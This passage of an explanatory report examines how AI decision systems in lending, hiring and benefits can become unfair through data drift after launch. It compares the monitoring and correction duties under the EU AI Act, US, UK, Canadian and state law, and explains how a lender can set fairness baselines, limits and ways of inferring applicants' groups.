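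If a provider has reason to consider that its system does not comply with the Act, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and to inform deployers. If the system also creates a risk under Article 79(1), the provider must investigate the causes with the deployer that reported the problem, and inform the authority. An unfair outcome triggers these duties only if it involves a breach of the Act. If a provider believes that its data sets cannot lose compliance after launch, drift may never trigger the duty to take corrective action.

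Serious incidents have their own reporting rule. A breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights counts as a serious incident if an "incident or malfunctioning" of the system directly or indirectly led to it. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authority. Under Article 73, the provider must report the incident once it has established a likely link to the system, and no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, learned of the incident.

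This rule suits sudden failures better than drift. The example lender's model applied the same rules to a changed group of applicants, so it did not malfunction, and the incident has no obvious date. A gap between groups also does not breach equality law if the lender can justify it, so someone has to decide whether the gap is legally justified before the 15 days have a clear starting point.

### When a repair counts as a substantial modification

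Repairing a system can create new duties. A substantial modification, under Article 3(23), is a change to an AI system after launch that meets two conditions:

- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, which is the process of showing that the system meets the Act's requirements.
- It affects the system's compliance with those requirements, or it alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

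*Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment after such a change. A deployer that makes the change becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties. The lender could become a provider by retraining a model it had bought.

Retraining a system in response to drift can be a substantial modification, but drift alone cannot, however unfair the results become, because it is not a change to the system. CERRE describes two borderline cases. In one, an employer regularly retrains its hiring model on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift performance between demographic groups. In the other, an employer changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off through the settings the vendor provides. Neither employer adds new kinds of data or new functions, but the risks to applicants may change.

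The definition also leaves unclear whether an improvement counts as substantial. Retraining that narrows an error-rate gap "affects" compliance in the ordinary sense of the word, and Recital 128 is broader still, covering changes that "may affect" compliance. CERRE derives a rule of thumb from the Blue Guide, older EU guidance on product rules, under which a change is substantial if it calls for new safeguards because it introduces a hazard, increases the risk or falls outside what the first risk assessment covered. A repair that only reduces unfairness would not count under that test, but few repairs have only that effect. In the surgical study by Davis and colleagues, for instance, updating the pneumonia model improved its predictions but left a wider calibration gap between women and men than in the frozen version.

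A provider can avoid much of this uncertainty by planning ahead. Article 43(4) exempts changes to systems that continue to learn if the provider determined the changes at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. A frozen model that staff retrain every year may not qualify as a system that continues to learn, but its provider can rely on the definition itself, which excludes any change foreseen or planned in the initial assessment.

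The provider therefore has some control over how often it must repeat the assessment. CERRE calls this a strategic choice, and adds that changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. How precisely the provider states those limits matters a lot for fairness. For example, a plan only to "retrain every year" might seem to cover a new model that refuses many more creditworthy people in group B. If the provider also specified the data, the features and the largest acceptable gap between groups, it would be clear when a change had gone beyond the plan.

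A new assessment is less burdensome than it may appear. Providers of credit models assess their own systems, because biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems for which the Act involves an outside assessor. CERRE notes that, under the Blue Guide, a provider need not repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect. If a lender becomes a provider, the 2026 amendments oblige the original provider to supply the necessary documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access. An original provider that fails to do this can be fined.

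### Systems launched before the start date

Many systems now in use may never come under these rules. Article 111(2), as amended in 2026, applies the Act to high-risk systems launched before the start date only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". For Annex III systems, the sensible reading of the start date is 2 December 2027. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities, such as a benefits agency's model from 2025, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody has altered the system. The Act's bans on certain practices also apply to older systems.

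On this wording, drift alone does not make the rules apply to an older system whose model is frozen, because drift changes the applicants or their outcomes, not the system's design. A recital in the European Union's amending regulation supports this reading, since it keeps older systems exempt "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged". This is less certain for a system that learns automatically, because drift then changes the model itself. It is unclear whether the exemption for changes planned in advance would cover such a system, since that exemption depends on a conformity assessment that an older system never had.

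Redesigning the system to repair it could bring it under the Act, but the Act does not define a significant change in design. Recital 177 of the original Act treats the term as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. This only partly helps, because the definition of substantial modification compares a change with an earlier assessment, which older systems lack. The table applies the two tests to the lender's options, based on a reading of the text rather than settled law.

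| Event | New assessment for a system already assessed under the Act? | Does the Act begin to apply to an older system? |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants change and the model stays frozen | No | No, unless it is intended for public authorities |
| The lender moves the approval cut-off within a range the provider planned for | No | Probably not, as a setting is not usually part of the design |
| The lender retrains the same type of model on recent applicants, without a plan | Yes, if this affects compliance | Unclear |
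| The lender adds new kinds of data or replaces the model with another type | Probably, unless planned | Probably |

This gives the provider of an older system a reason to leave it unchanged, or to move a cut-off instead of rebuilding a model that needs it. The incentive is stronger the more the provider expects compliance to cost.

The exemption also extends to some new customers. Under the same recital, a provider that lawfully supplied one unit of a system before the start date can go on supplying the same type and model under the old rules. A vendor could therefore sell an unchanged credit model to lenders in another country in 2029. This matters because accuracy can vary more between groups in a new population, as it did for the skin-condition model that Schrouff and colleagues tested, whose accuracy varied far more between age groups in Colombia than in the service where it was trained.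 A move like that changes the population completely but not the design. It might still bring the system under the Act if it altered the intended purpose, because Recital 177 mentions changes of purpose as well as design. However, Article 111(2) mentions only design.

### Start dates and missing guidance

Article 72 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* lists no exception for Chapter IX, which contains the article. But Article 72 requires providers to monitor whether high-risk systems comply with Section 2 of Chapter III. For Annex III systems, neither that section nor the rules that classify a system as high-risk apply until 2 December 2027, so providers have no compliance to monitor before then. In practice, the duty therefore covers only Annex III systems launched on or after that date,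 or significantly redesigned after it. The same reasoning applies to incident reports under Article 73.

The 2026 amendments did not change the wording of Articles 9, 15, 20, 26 and 73, but they did change Article 72(3). The original version called for a binding template for monitoring plans. The amended version calls for guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027, and a recital describes the template as voluntary. One reason the European Union gives is that providers can adapt monitoring to their own organisations. But two providers of similar credit models may then monitor different things, and Article 72 does not expressly require either to report figures by group.

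The amendments also let a deployer meet part of the fundamental rights assessment by cross-referring to its data protection assessment. Another amendment, Article 4a, allows deployers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data to detect bias. A revised Article 77 governs how equality bodies obtain documents.

By mid-2026, the European Commission had not issued guidance on the hardest questions. Its text of *Article 96* requires it to issue guidelines on substantial modification and, since the amendments, on deployers' duties under Article 26, but sets no deadline for either. In January 2026, Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) reported that the Commission's AI Office was drafting guidelines that year. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explained that the draft published in May dealt only with whether a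 system is high-risk, and that guidance on compliance would follow. In June, CERRE still described the guidelines on substantial modification as forthcoming. A provider writing a change plan should check whether they have since appeared and, if not, record its own reasons for treating a change as planned or minor.

### Equality law already applies

A lender can already be liable in the EU for a model that has become unfair. Directive 2000/43/EC prohibits discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin in access to goods and services, and Directive 2004/113/EC does the same for sex. Both cover credit and take effect through national law. In employment, Directive 2000/78/EC adds religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, and Directive 2006/54/EC covers sex. None of the four directives prohibits age or disability discrimination in lending, though national laws may.

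The EU equality directives prohibit indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The practice is lawful if it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. Neither intent nor the launch date matters, because the legal test is how the practice affects people when it is applied to them. If a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the burden of proof passes to the defendant.

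Suppose group B is an ethnic minority. The downturn cut its approval rate far more than group A's. The lender could argue that predicting repayment is a legitimate aim and that its scores are still calibrated in each band. But it now refuses 30% of group B's creditworthy applicants and 22% of group A's, and a court could ask whether another model would predict repayment as well with less harm. The lender could not answer that with a justification written for the launch figures.

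Equality law does not generally require a lender to monitor its model, so an applicant may never learn of the pattern behind a refusal. But it also applies to older systems. A provider that avoids a redesign to stay outside the AI Act leaves its customers open to discrimination claims for as long as they use the unfair model.

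## What the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada require after launch

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act's monitoring duties. Since 2025, federal agencies have also narrowed the discrimination law that might otherwise lead a deployer to check for drift. Some states have added their own duties. In the United Kingdom and Canada, public bodies have the clearest continuing duties, so a benefits agency may have more to do after launch than a private lender with a similar model.

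### Why an old test result is no defence

US discrimination law applies to each decision as an organisation makes it. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 makes an employer liable if it "uses a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact" and cannot justify the practice. The Office of Legal Counsel quotes this wording in its June 2026 opinion. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) protects applicants in every aspect of a credit transaction, according to *12 CFR Part 1002* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the federal rules on consumer lending. Neither statute exempts a practice because it passed a fairness test at launch.

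In *Lewis v. City of Chicago* (2010), the US Supreme Court considered a hiring rule that never changed. Chicago tested applicants to its fire department in 1995, set a cut-off score and hired from the resulting list in rounds over several years. A group of Black applicants missed the deadline for challenging the adoption of the cut-off, but the court held unanimously that they could challenge its later use. A frozen model with a fixed threshold is much like that cut-off, although the case concerned only deadlines and the pool of applicants had not changed.

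A launch test can still help show that the deployer chose the model in good faith, which matters more now that federal agencies concentrate on intent. But the example lender's launch ratio of 0.92 gives a court little evidence about someone refused during the downturn, when the ratio was 0.69.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The unfairness that drift causes is usually unintended. Disparate impact is the legal theory that fits drift best because it requires no proof of intent, but US federal agencies are abandoning it. Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

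The change has gone furthest in lending. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing the "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements ECOA. It adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). In the final rule, the CFPB states that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The effective date is 21 July 2026, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The report also notes that the CFPB counted reduced monitoring among the rule's benefits to lenders but had no data to quantify the savings. According to the same report, the CFPB accepted that some consumers may face weaker legal protection or greater barriers to credit.

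At least two lawsuits are challenging the rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed one on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), published by the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described that suit as widening an existing legal battle. Courts now decide for themselves what a statute means, so they may reject the CFPB's reading of ECOA. A win for the claimants might still do little for people already refused credit, because ECOA protects creditors that followed an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down.

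The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces ECOA against many non-bank lenders, has also stopped bringing disparate-impact claims (Berry, August 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). An applicant in group B would therefore need evidence of intent for federal regulators to accept a claim. The lender's knowledge of the gap would probably not be enough. The Supreme Court held in a 1979 equal protection case that discriminatory purpose means acting because of a harmful effect, not merely in spite of it.

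Disparate impact has a firmer basis in employment, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991 and an agency can't repeal a statute. What has changed is enforcement. Representative Bobby Scott noted in a letter to the EEOC's chair that the agency had announced in September 2025 that it would end its disparate-impact investigations. Workers can still sue. Under the statute, a case has three steps:

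1. The claimant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The Office of Legal Counsel reads each step in the employer's favour. Causation matters most for drift, because the opinion would require a claimant to show that the practice itself, not "external factors", caused the disparity. Suppose a downturn leaves gaps in the work histories of group B's members, and an unchanged hiring model then rejects more of them. The employer would blame the downturn. The claimant would reply that the downturn caused the gaps, but the model turned them into rejections. The claimant's argument seems stronger where the gaps are a poor predictor of job performance.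 Even so, a court that adopted the opinion's approach would make drift cases unusually hard to bring, because an outside event always precedes the disparity.

The opinion also lowers the employer's burden at the second step, which the Justice Department summarises as showing that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. At the third step, a retrained model is an obvious alternative to a stale one, but proving that it works equally well requires recent data that usually only the employer has.

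The opinion does not bind the courts. According to Husch Blackwell, former EEOC leaders have argued that Supreme Court decisions allow both parts of Title VII to be enforced as written, and that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. The EEOC's plan to rescind its part of the 1978 selection guidelines would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply them, according to an agency statement quoted in the National Law Review.

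In 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact (Nixon Peabody, 2026). In January 2026 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to remove its own disparate-impact regulations and leave the question to the courts. In August it extended the plan to its rules for recipients of federal funds (HUD, 2026). These are still proposals, and even a final rule would leave the 2015 decision in place. Because the Fair Housing Act covers home loans as well as rentals and sales, a mortgage lender can still face a federal disparate-impact claim, while a car-loan company cannot under the CFPB's new rule.

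State law is the other main source of liability. Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, reported that fourteen attorneys general issued guidance in September affirming that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending. (NFHA is the National Fair Housing Alliance, which campaigns against housing discrimination.) The Massachusetts attorney general had already reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest Operations in July 2025, over allegations that included failing to test its underwriting model for disparate impact.

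A deployer that stops measuring group outcomes because of the federal changes takes a risk. The law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that adverse-impact analysis is a method of measurement not tied to one legal theory. The same figures can appear in a claim of intentional discrimination or in a state case.

### What bank supervisors expect

In April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance to banks on checking their models, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is the closest federal policy comes to a general expectation that lenders will watch for drift. It describes ongoing monitoring as checking whether a model performs as expected given possible changes in "products, exposures, activities, clients, data relevance, or market conditions". A bank should also compare the model's outputs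 with real outcomes. If performance deteriorates, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.

In the lender example, the downturn changed both the lender's clients and its market. But the guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", whereas the 2011 version referred to adverse consequences in general. A bank could therefore follow the guidance carefully and still measure only financial harm.

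Such a bank might notice little change if its figures matched the lender's. Bad loans stay at 5 per 100 applicants, because the model's rate of wrongful approvals is the same in both score bands. If group B makes up a tenth of applicants, the share of approved borrowers who default rises from 8.4% at launch to 8.9% in the downturn, because the lender makes slightly fewer loans. A credit risk team might well regard that as a good result in a recession, even though the model refuses a larger share of group B's creditworthy applicants.

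Portfolio size creates a similar gap in oversight. The guidance ties the depth of oversight to a model's materiality, which depends on its purpose and exposure, and lists portfolio size as one measure of exposure. A small loan product might therefore get light monitoring even if most of its customers belong to one protected group.

The guidance is more helpful on vendor models, where its principles still apply when a vendor withholds its code, data or methods. Sound practice includes understanding how the model was developed, monitoring it and checking its results against outcomes. A bank therefore can't rely on a vendor's launch test alone. It can measure approval and repayment by group without seeing the code if it has lawful access to group data.

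The new guidance does not bind banks. The regulators wrote that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although they may still act on a violation of law or an unsafe practice that results from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to smaller ones only where their models are unusually important or complex. The guidance sets no interval for reviewing models, whereas SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year.

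The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. It covers a conventional machine-learning credit score but not a language model that reads loan applications and recommends decisions. For the excluded tools, it refers banks to their general risk management. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the version for national banks, announced plans to ask the public about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. It also rescinded 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The appendix to that guidance covered compliance as well as financial soundness.

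### Colorado's two AI acts

Colorado came close to having the strongest post-launch fairness duty in the United States. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. It defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact, so a claimant would not always have had to prove intent.

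Colorado's original AI act never took effect. The state had postponed its start date from February to 30 June 2026, and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The governor signed its replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), on 14 May. The new act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

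| Situation | 2024 act, which never applied | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| A year passes and the model is unchanged | New impact assessment and a review for discrimination | No duty |
| Retraining creates a new risk of discrimination | New impact assessment within 90 days | Developer notifies deployers if the update is material |
| Developer's testing finds that a system has probably caused discrimination | Developer tells the attorney general and deployers within 90 days | Developer notifies deployers if it changes the stated limitations or safeguards |
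| The system contributes to a refusal | Reasons, a chance to correct data and an appeal | Notice within 30 days, a chance to correct data and human review where commercially reasonable |

The first row matters most for drift because the 2024 act required deployers to check every system for discrimination at least once a year, even if nobody had altered it. The example lender would have had to repeat this check after the downturn, although a fixed yearly date could have left the problem undiscovered for months.

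The 2026 act focuses on changes to software. It defines a material update as an update, patch, release, revision or new version that is likely to affect the system's performance or its intended use. This definition does not cover a model that stays the same while its applicants change. The act requires developers to give deployers instructions for monitoring, where applicable, and to notify them when a system's limitations change. A vendor that learned its model treats one group much worse in a recession, and revised its documentation accordingly, would therefore have to tell deployers. But the provisions on developers and deployers do not require either to look for such problems.

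In 2026, the Colorado General Assembly also changed its 2024 definition of an "intentional and substantial modification" from a deliberate change that creates a new foreseeable risk of discrimination to one that materially changes the system's use. Retraining that harms group B but leaves the system's purpose alone therefore no longer qualifies as a modification. A lender that builds a model only for its own use does not count as a developer, so it does not have to notify anyone of updates.

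Individual rights do not fill the gap, because the problem appears only when someone compares groups. A refused applicant can ask for a review by someone trained for the task who has the power to overturn the decision, but the reviewer sees only one file. In the example lender's downturn, each file might look like a reasonable refusal.

The act's record-keeping rules could still help an investigator. For at least three years after each decision, deployers must keep the records needed to show compliance, which may include version numbers and logs of changes. If these show that the same model was in use before and after fairness fell, that would point to drift as the cause. But the records need not include applicants' groups or outcomes.

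Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) explain in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* that only the attorney general can bring a case under the act, and that until 2030 a business generally has 60 days to correct a violation first. Developers and deployers may also be liable under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination law, in proportion to their fault, and they cannot use a contract to shift the cost of their own discriminatory acts to someone else. For a lender with a drifting model, that liability may be a stronger reason to monitor than the notice rules.

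Colorado's 2026 act goes further than EU law in one respect. It covers decisions made after its start date regardless of when the system was launched, so leaving an old model unchanged does not exempt a deployer.

### Colorado's insurers and California's employers

Insurers in Colorado face stricter rules. A 2021 state law, section 10-3-1104.9 of the Colorado Revised Statutes, prohibits them from using outside consumer data, or models that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate. Marmor and colleagues note that insurers subject to this law are deemed to comply with the 2026 AI act. The state's Division of Insurance first applied detailed governance rules to life insurers in 2023 and extended them to car and health insurers in October 2025. The rules require insurers to document how they test for unfair discrimination and monitor their models, including for drift, and to report to the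 division.

The governance rules leave much of the testing method to the insurer, so two insurers can both report that they tested for discrimination while measuring different things. A more exact draft from 2023 would have required life insurers to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses and then compare approval rates and premiums, but the division had not adopted it by mid-2025.

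California regulates automated decisions through employment law and privacy law. Its Civil Rights Council's employment rules, in effect since 1 October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for at least four years. Bias testing is optional but relevant to a discrimination claim or defence, and the factors considered include how recent the test was and how the employer responded to the results. Because recency counts, the rules address drift more directly than most US rules do. A good test result from 2025 would be weak evidence in 2027 if the pool of applicants had become very different.

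The privacy rules that the California Privacy Protection Agency adopted in 2025 require many businesses to assess the risks of using automated technology for significant decisions. Businesses must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change in the processing. Whether a change in the population would count is debatable. Drift can increase the harm to consumers, which is one of the tests for a material change. But the rules also refer to changes relating to the processing activity, and a frozen model processes data just as it did before. Discrimination is one of the harms a business may consider, but the rules do not prescribe a comparison between groups. They also have little effect on the example lender, because California's privacy statute exempts data covered by the federal financial privacy law.

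New York City's Local Law 144, by contrast, requires employers to have a recent bias audit that compares groups.

### The United Kingdom's continuing duty

In Great Britain, section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. Courts treat this public sector equality duty as continuing, so an authority that considers equality when it buys a system must consider it again while the system is in use.

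The leading case on automated systems is *Bridges* (2020), about South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition in public places. The Court of Appeal found that the force had breached the public sector equality duty because it had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The claimant did not have to prove bias. The manufacturer had refused, for commercial reasons, to reveal its training data. The court accepted that this might be understandable, but held that the force still had its own duty to check.

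According to the evidence in the case, the force had analysed the people the system flagged but had deleted the data of everyone who passed the cameras without a match. Nobody could therefore work out whether the system wrongly flagged members of one group more often than another.

*Bridges* concerned a trial deployment, and the court did not say how often an authority must repeat its checks. The sensible reading is that an authority using a system long term should repeat them at regular intervals, and sooner if it learns of a relevant change. The equality duty concerns the process and does not require a particular result. An authority that finds a gap, considers it properly and keeps the system may have complied with the duty, but it could still face a claim for indirect discrimination.

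The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to flag possible fraud in requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. An internal fairness analysis from February 2024, released after a freedom of information request, found statistically significant differences in outcomes by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department judged that the model remained reasonable and proportionate, partly because staff make the final decisions. It had not yet analysed race, sex or several other protected characteristics.

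The department had already agreed, at the Public Accounts Committee's request, to report annually to Parliament on how its data analytics affect protected groups. Repeated analyses could reveal drift if they use the same measures each year and include the figures. Calling differences "significant" does not show whether they are growing. Even a tiny difference can be statistically significant in a very large caseload, and a real difference in a small group can go undetected.

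The equality duty does not cover a private lender unless it exercises public functions, but the lender must still comply with the Equality Act's ban on indirect discrimination in services. The Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty, which has applied to products on sale since July 2023, also requires firms to monitor the outcomes their retail customers receive and to be able to identify whether one group is getting different outcomes from another. It does not prescribe an impact ratio or an error-rate gap. A lender that examined only its existing borrowers would miss the applicants it had refused.

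### Canada's scheduled reviews

In Canada, the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019 and amended in June 2025, covers systems that federal departments use to make administrative decisions or to support the officials who make them. Before launch, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as more human involvement.

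To address drift, the directive requires departments to monitor outcomes on a schedule, both to guard against unintended results and to check that the system complies with the law. They must also review and update the impact assessment on a schedule and when the system's functions or scope change. The scheduled review must happen even if nobody has altered the system, whereas many duties in the EU and Colorado depend on someone noticing a problem or changing the software.

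The department sets the monitoring schedule, so the protection depends on how often it checks. The directive expressly requires departments to test data for unintended bias before launch, but for the period after launch it refers to outcomes in general. A department could track processing times and overall error rates and still miss a widening gap between groups, although reviewing only those figures would fit poorly with the directive's concern for unintended results.

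The directive does not cover private lenders. Canada's banks must comply with human rights law, which covers unintended discriminatory effects. From May 2027, they must also follow new model risk guidance from their supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions. A broader bill on private-sector AI lapsed in Parliament in January 2025.

### How the duties compare

In the table, "measured" means that the rule requires the organisation to compare results for different groups of people.

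| Law or guidance | Who must act | Trigger | Frequency | Must group outcomes be measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal discrimination law | Employers, lenders and housing providers | Each decision | No set interval | No, but the figures can be evidence |
| SR 26-2 (not binding) | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Use of a model | Depends on the model and its importance | No |
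| Colorado, 2024 act (never applied) | Deployers | Passage of time, or a modification that creates new risk | Yearly, and within 90 days of the modification | In effect, through the yearly review |
| Colorado, 2026 act | Deployers and developers | An adverse decision or a material update | Notice of a decision within 30 days; notice of an update within a reasonable time | No |
| Colorado insurance rules | Life, car and health insurers | Use of outside consumer data or models based on it | Ongoing, with reports to the state | Yes, but the insurer largely chooses the method |
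| California employment rules | Employers | Use of an automated system | Records kept for four years | No, but the date of any test matters |
| California privacy rules | Businesses covered by the state's privacy law | Passage of time or a material change | Every three years, and within 45 days of the change | No |
| Public sector equality duty, Great Britain | Public bodies | Exercise of public functions | Continuing | Not expressly, but *Bridges* requires reasonable checks for bias |
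| Consumer Duty, UK | Financial firms | Products for retail customers | Regular | Yes, among customers |
| Canada's directive | Federal departments | The schedule, or a change in functions or scope | Set by the department | Not expressly after launch |

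## Setting the baseline and securing the data

Few of these laws tell a deployer what to measure, so a deployer that wants to notice drift has to set its own baseline. A baseline is a record of fairness and performance figures, with the population and dates they cover, to compare with later figures. The deployer should set it before launch, because some of the data are hard to recover afterwards and anyone who picks a measure or a limit after seeing the results can pick one that the system passes.

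### A measure that fits the decision

A fairness metric is best chosen by looking at the harm that a mistake does. Black and colleagues observe that efforts to make a model fair often just enforce an arbitrarily chosen metric. If a lender uses its score to set interest rates, calibration matters most, because the lender will overcharge a group whose risk the score overstates. If a benefits agency uses a model to flag fraud, the main harm falls on honest claimants, so the agency should compare how often it wrongly flags them in each group. The example lender makes yes-or-no decisions, and the harm is refusing people who would have repaid.

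The impact ratio is relevant to the first step of both a US disparate-impact claim and an EU claim of indirect discrimination. The lender's defence depends on how well the model predicts repayment, so the lender also needs error rates and calibration.

The example lender should probably use the impact ratio as its main measure, since it can calculate that immediately, and record the other two as well. If it had relied on calibration alone, it would have seen nothing wrong in the downturn. It could not have calculated the error-rate gap directly, because that depends on outcomes for people it refused.

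### Population, dates and groups

The reference population should be the people the system will assess, which for a lender means applicants, not residents or existing borrowers. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) reports that Hispanic people made up 45% of residents in the Los Angeles area but 17% of mortgage applicants there in 2023. A lender that used residents as its baseline would mistake that difference for drift in the system's first week.

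The baseline period should be long enough to cover seasonal changes in who applies, and the lender should note the economic conditions at the time. The lender should also record the mix of files in each group, which in our example is the share of each group's files in the high score band. Without those shares, the lender could see the impact ratio fall but could not tell whether the applicants had changed or a colleague had moved the cut-off.

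Some deployers replace the baseline every year with the latest figures, which hides slow decline. If the ratio started at 0.92 and fell by 0.03 a year, no annual comparison would look alarming, but after five years the ratio would be 0.77. The lender can add newer baselines as the business changes, but it should keep comparing against the first one.

The groups to track are, at a minimum, those the law protects in that kind of decision. Intersections of these groups matter too, because a group's average can hide disparities within it. Group B's approval rate of 40% in the downturn could be the average of 50% for men and 30% for women, if equal numbers of each applied. The women's rate would then be 0.52 of group A's, compared with 0.69 for group B as a whole. But each split leaves fewer people in each group. Ferrara proposes calculating the smallest disparity that could be detected in a group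 of a given size, which would let the lender record in advance which intersections it can monitor and which are too small to assess.

Tracking some groups that the law does not protect also helps. The downturn hit particular trades, and the lender could have tracked applicants' occupations without holding any sensitive data. A sharp fall among applicants from one trade would have prompted it to ask who works in that trade.

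### Limits, and who can stop the system

A limit is a figure at which someone must act. The Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk refers to banks' "established performance thresholds" but leaves each bank to set its own. For fairness, the lender can choose limits and use its own model to work out what shift in the data would reach them. Suppose it will review the model if the impact ratio falls below 0.85 and consider suspension below 0.75. If group A's approval rate stays at its launch level of 60%, the ratio reaches 0.85 when group B's share in the high band drops from 50% to 42%. The lender can then judge how likely such a drop is and whether it would want to be alerted to one.

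The lender should set limits for each group's own figures, such as a five-point fall in the approval rate, as well as for the gaps between groups. A gap can hold steady or narrow while results get worse.

Staff learn to dismiss the alarms if the limits are too tight. With limits that are too loose, the first warning may be a complaint. A lender with no limits would struggle to explain why it thought a ratio of 0.69 acceptable. Some lawyers will still see a reason not to write limits down, because a claimant could use them against a lender that crossed one and did nothing.

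The baseline document should name a person with the authority to suspend the system, and a deputy. The Federal Reserve's guidance warns about conflicts of interest between reporting lines and calls for the people who challenge a model to have independence and "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". A lender would not meet these standards if it gave the decision to its head of sales, whose bonus depends on loan volume, or to a junior analyst, who lacks that standing. A poor choice tends to cause a long delay between the first report of a problem and the first action.

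The lender also needs a fallback for the model, such as an earlier version or its loan officers, and it should measure the fallback's results by group before launch too. Otherwise, suspending the model could make matters worse without anyone knowing.

### When nobody has recorded the applicant's group

The lender can make these comparisons only if it knows, at least roughly, who belongs to which group. In the United States, lenders generally may not ask about race, except for mortgages, where federal law requires them to collect this information. Elsewhere, lenders may be allowed to ask but find that few people answer.

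| Source of group data | Main advantage | Main weakness | How it can drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants' own answers | Most accurate for those who answer | Many do not answer, and some lenders may not ask | The kind of person who answers changes |
| Survey of a sample of applicants | Can check the other sources | Small numbers and patchy response | Response differs from one survey to the next |
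| Inference from name and address | Covers almost everyone | Errors vary by group and place | Names, marriages and neighbourhoods change |
| Matching by a trusted third party | The lender never sees individual data | Needs a lawful route and good matching | The third party's records age |

Non-response can be severe. Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor (2025), in *STRATA*, note that only about a quarter of borrowers under the US Paycheck Protection Program, a pandemic loan scheme for small businesses, disclosed their race. If approved and refused applicants differ in their willingness to answer, the measured gap will be wrong even when every answer is true.

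Where answers are missing, US analysts often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method that the CFPB has used in fair-lending work. It combines two facts from census data, the racial mix of people with a given surname and where each racial group lives:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose that 30% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 70% are white, and that a Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's area. The weights are 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for Black and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for white, so the applicant has a 1.2 / 1.9 = 63% chance of being Black. The analyst can label the applicant Black or add 0.63 to the count of Black applicants. A variant, BIFSG, also uses the first name.

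### How inference errors change the measured gap

Both methods often label members of minorities as white. Chalavadi and colleagues, who work for a company with a rival model, found that BISG did this to 28% of non-white people in a test on voter records from three southern states. Their own model did it to 17.8%, but it performed very badly for some small groups. It correctly identified only 3.4% of Native American and Alaska Native voters, too few for any lender to monitor its treatment of those applicants this way.

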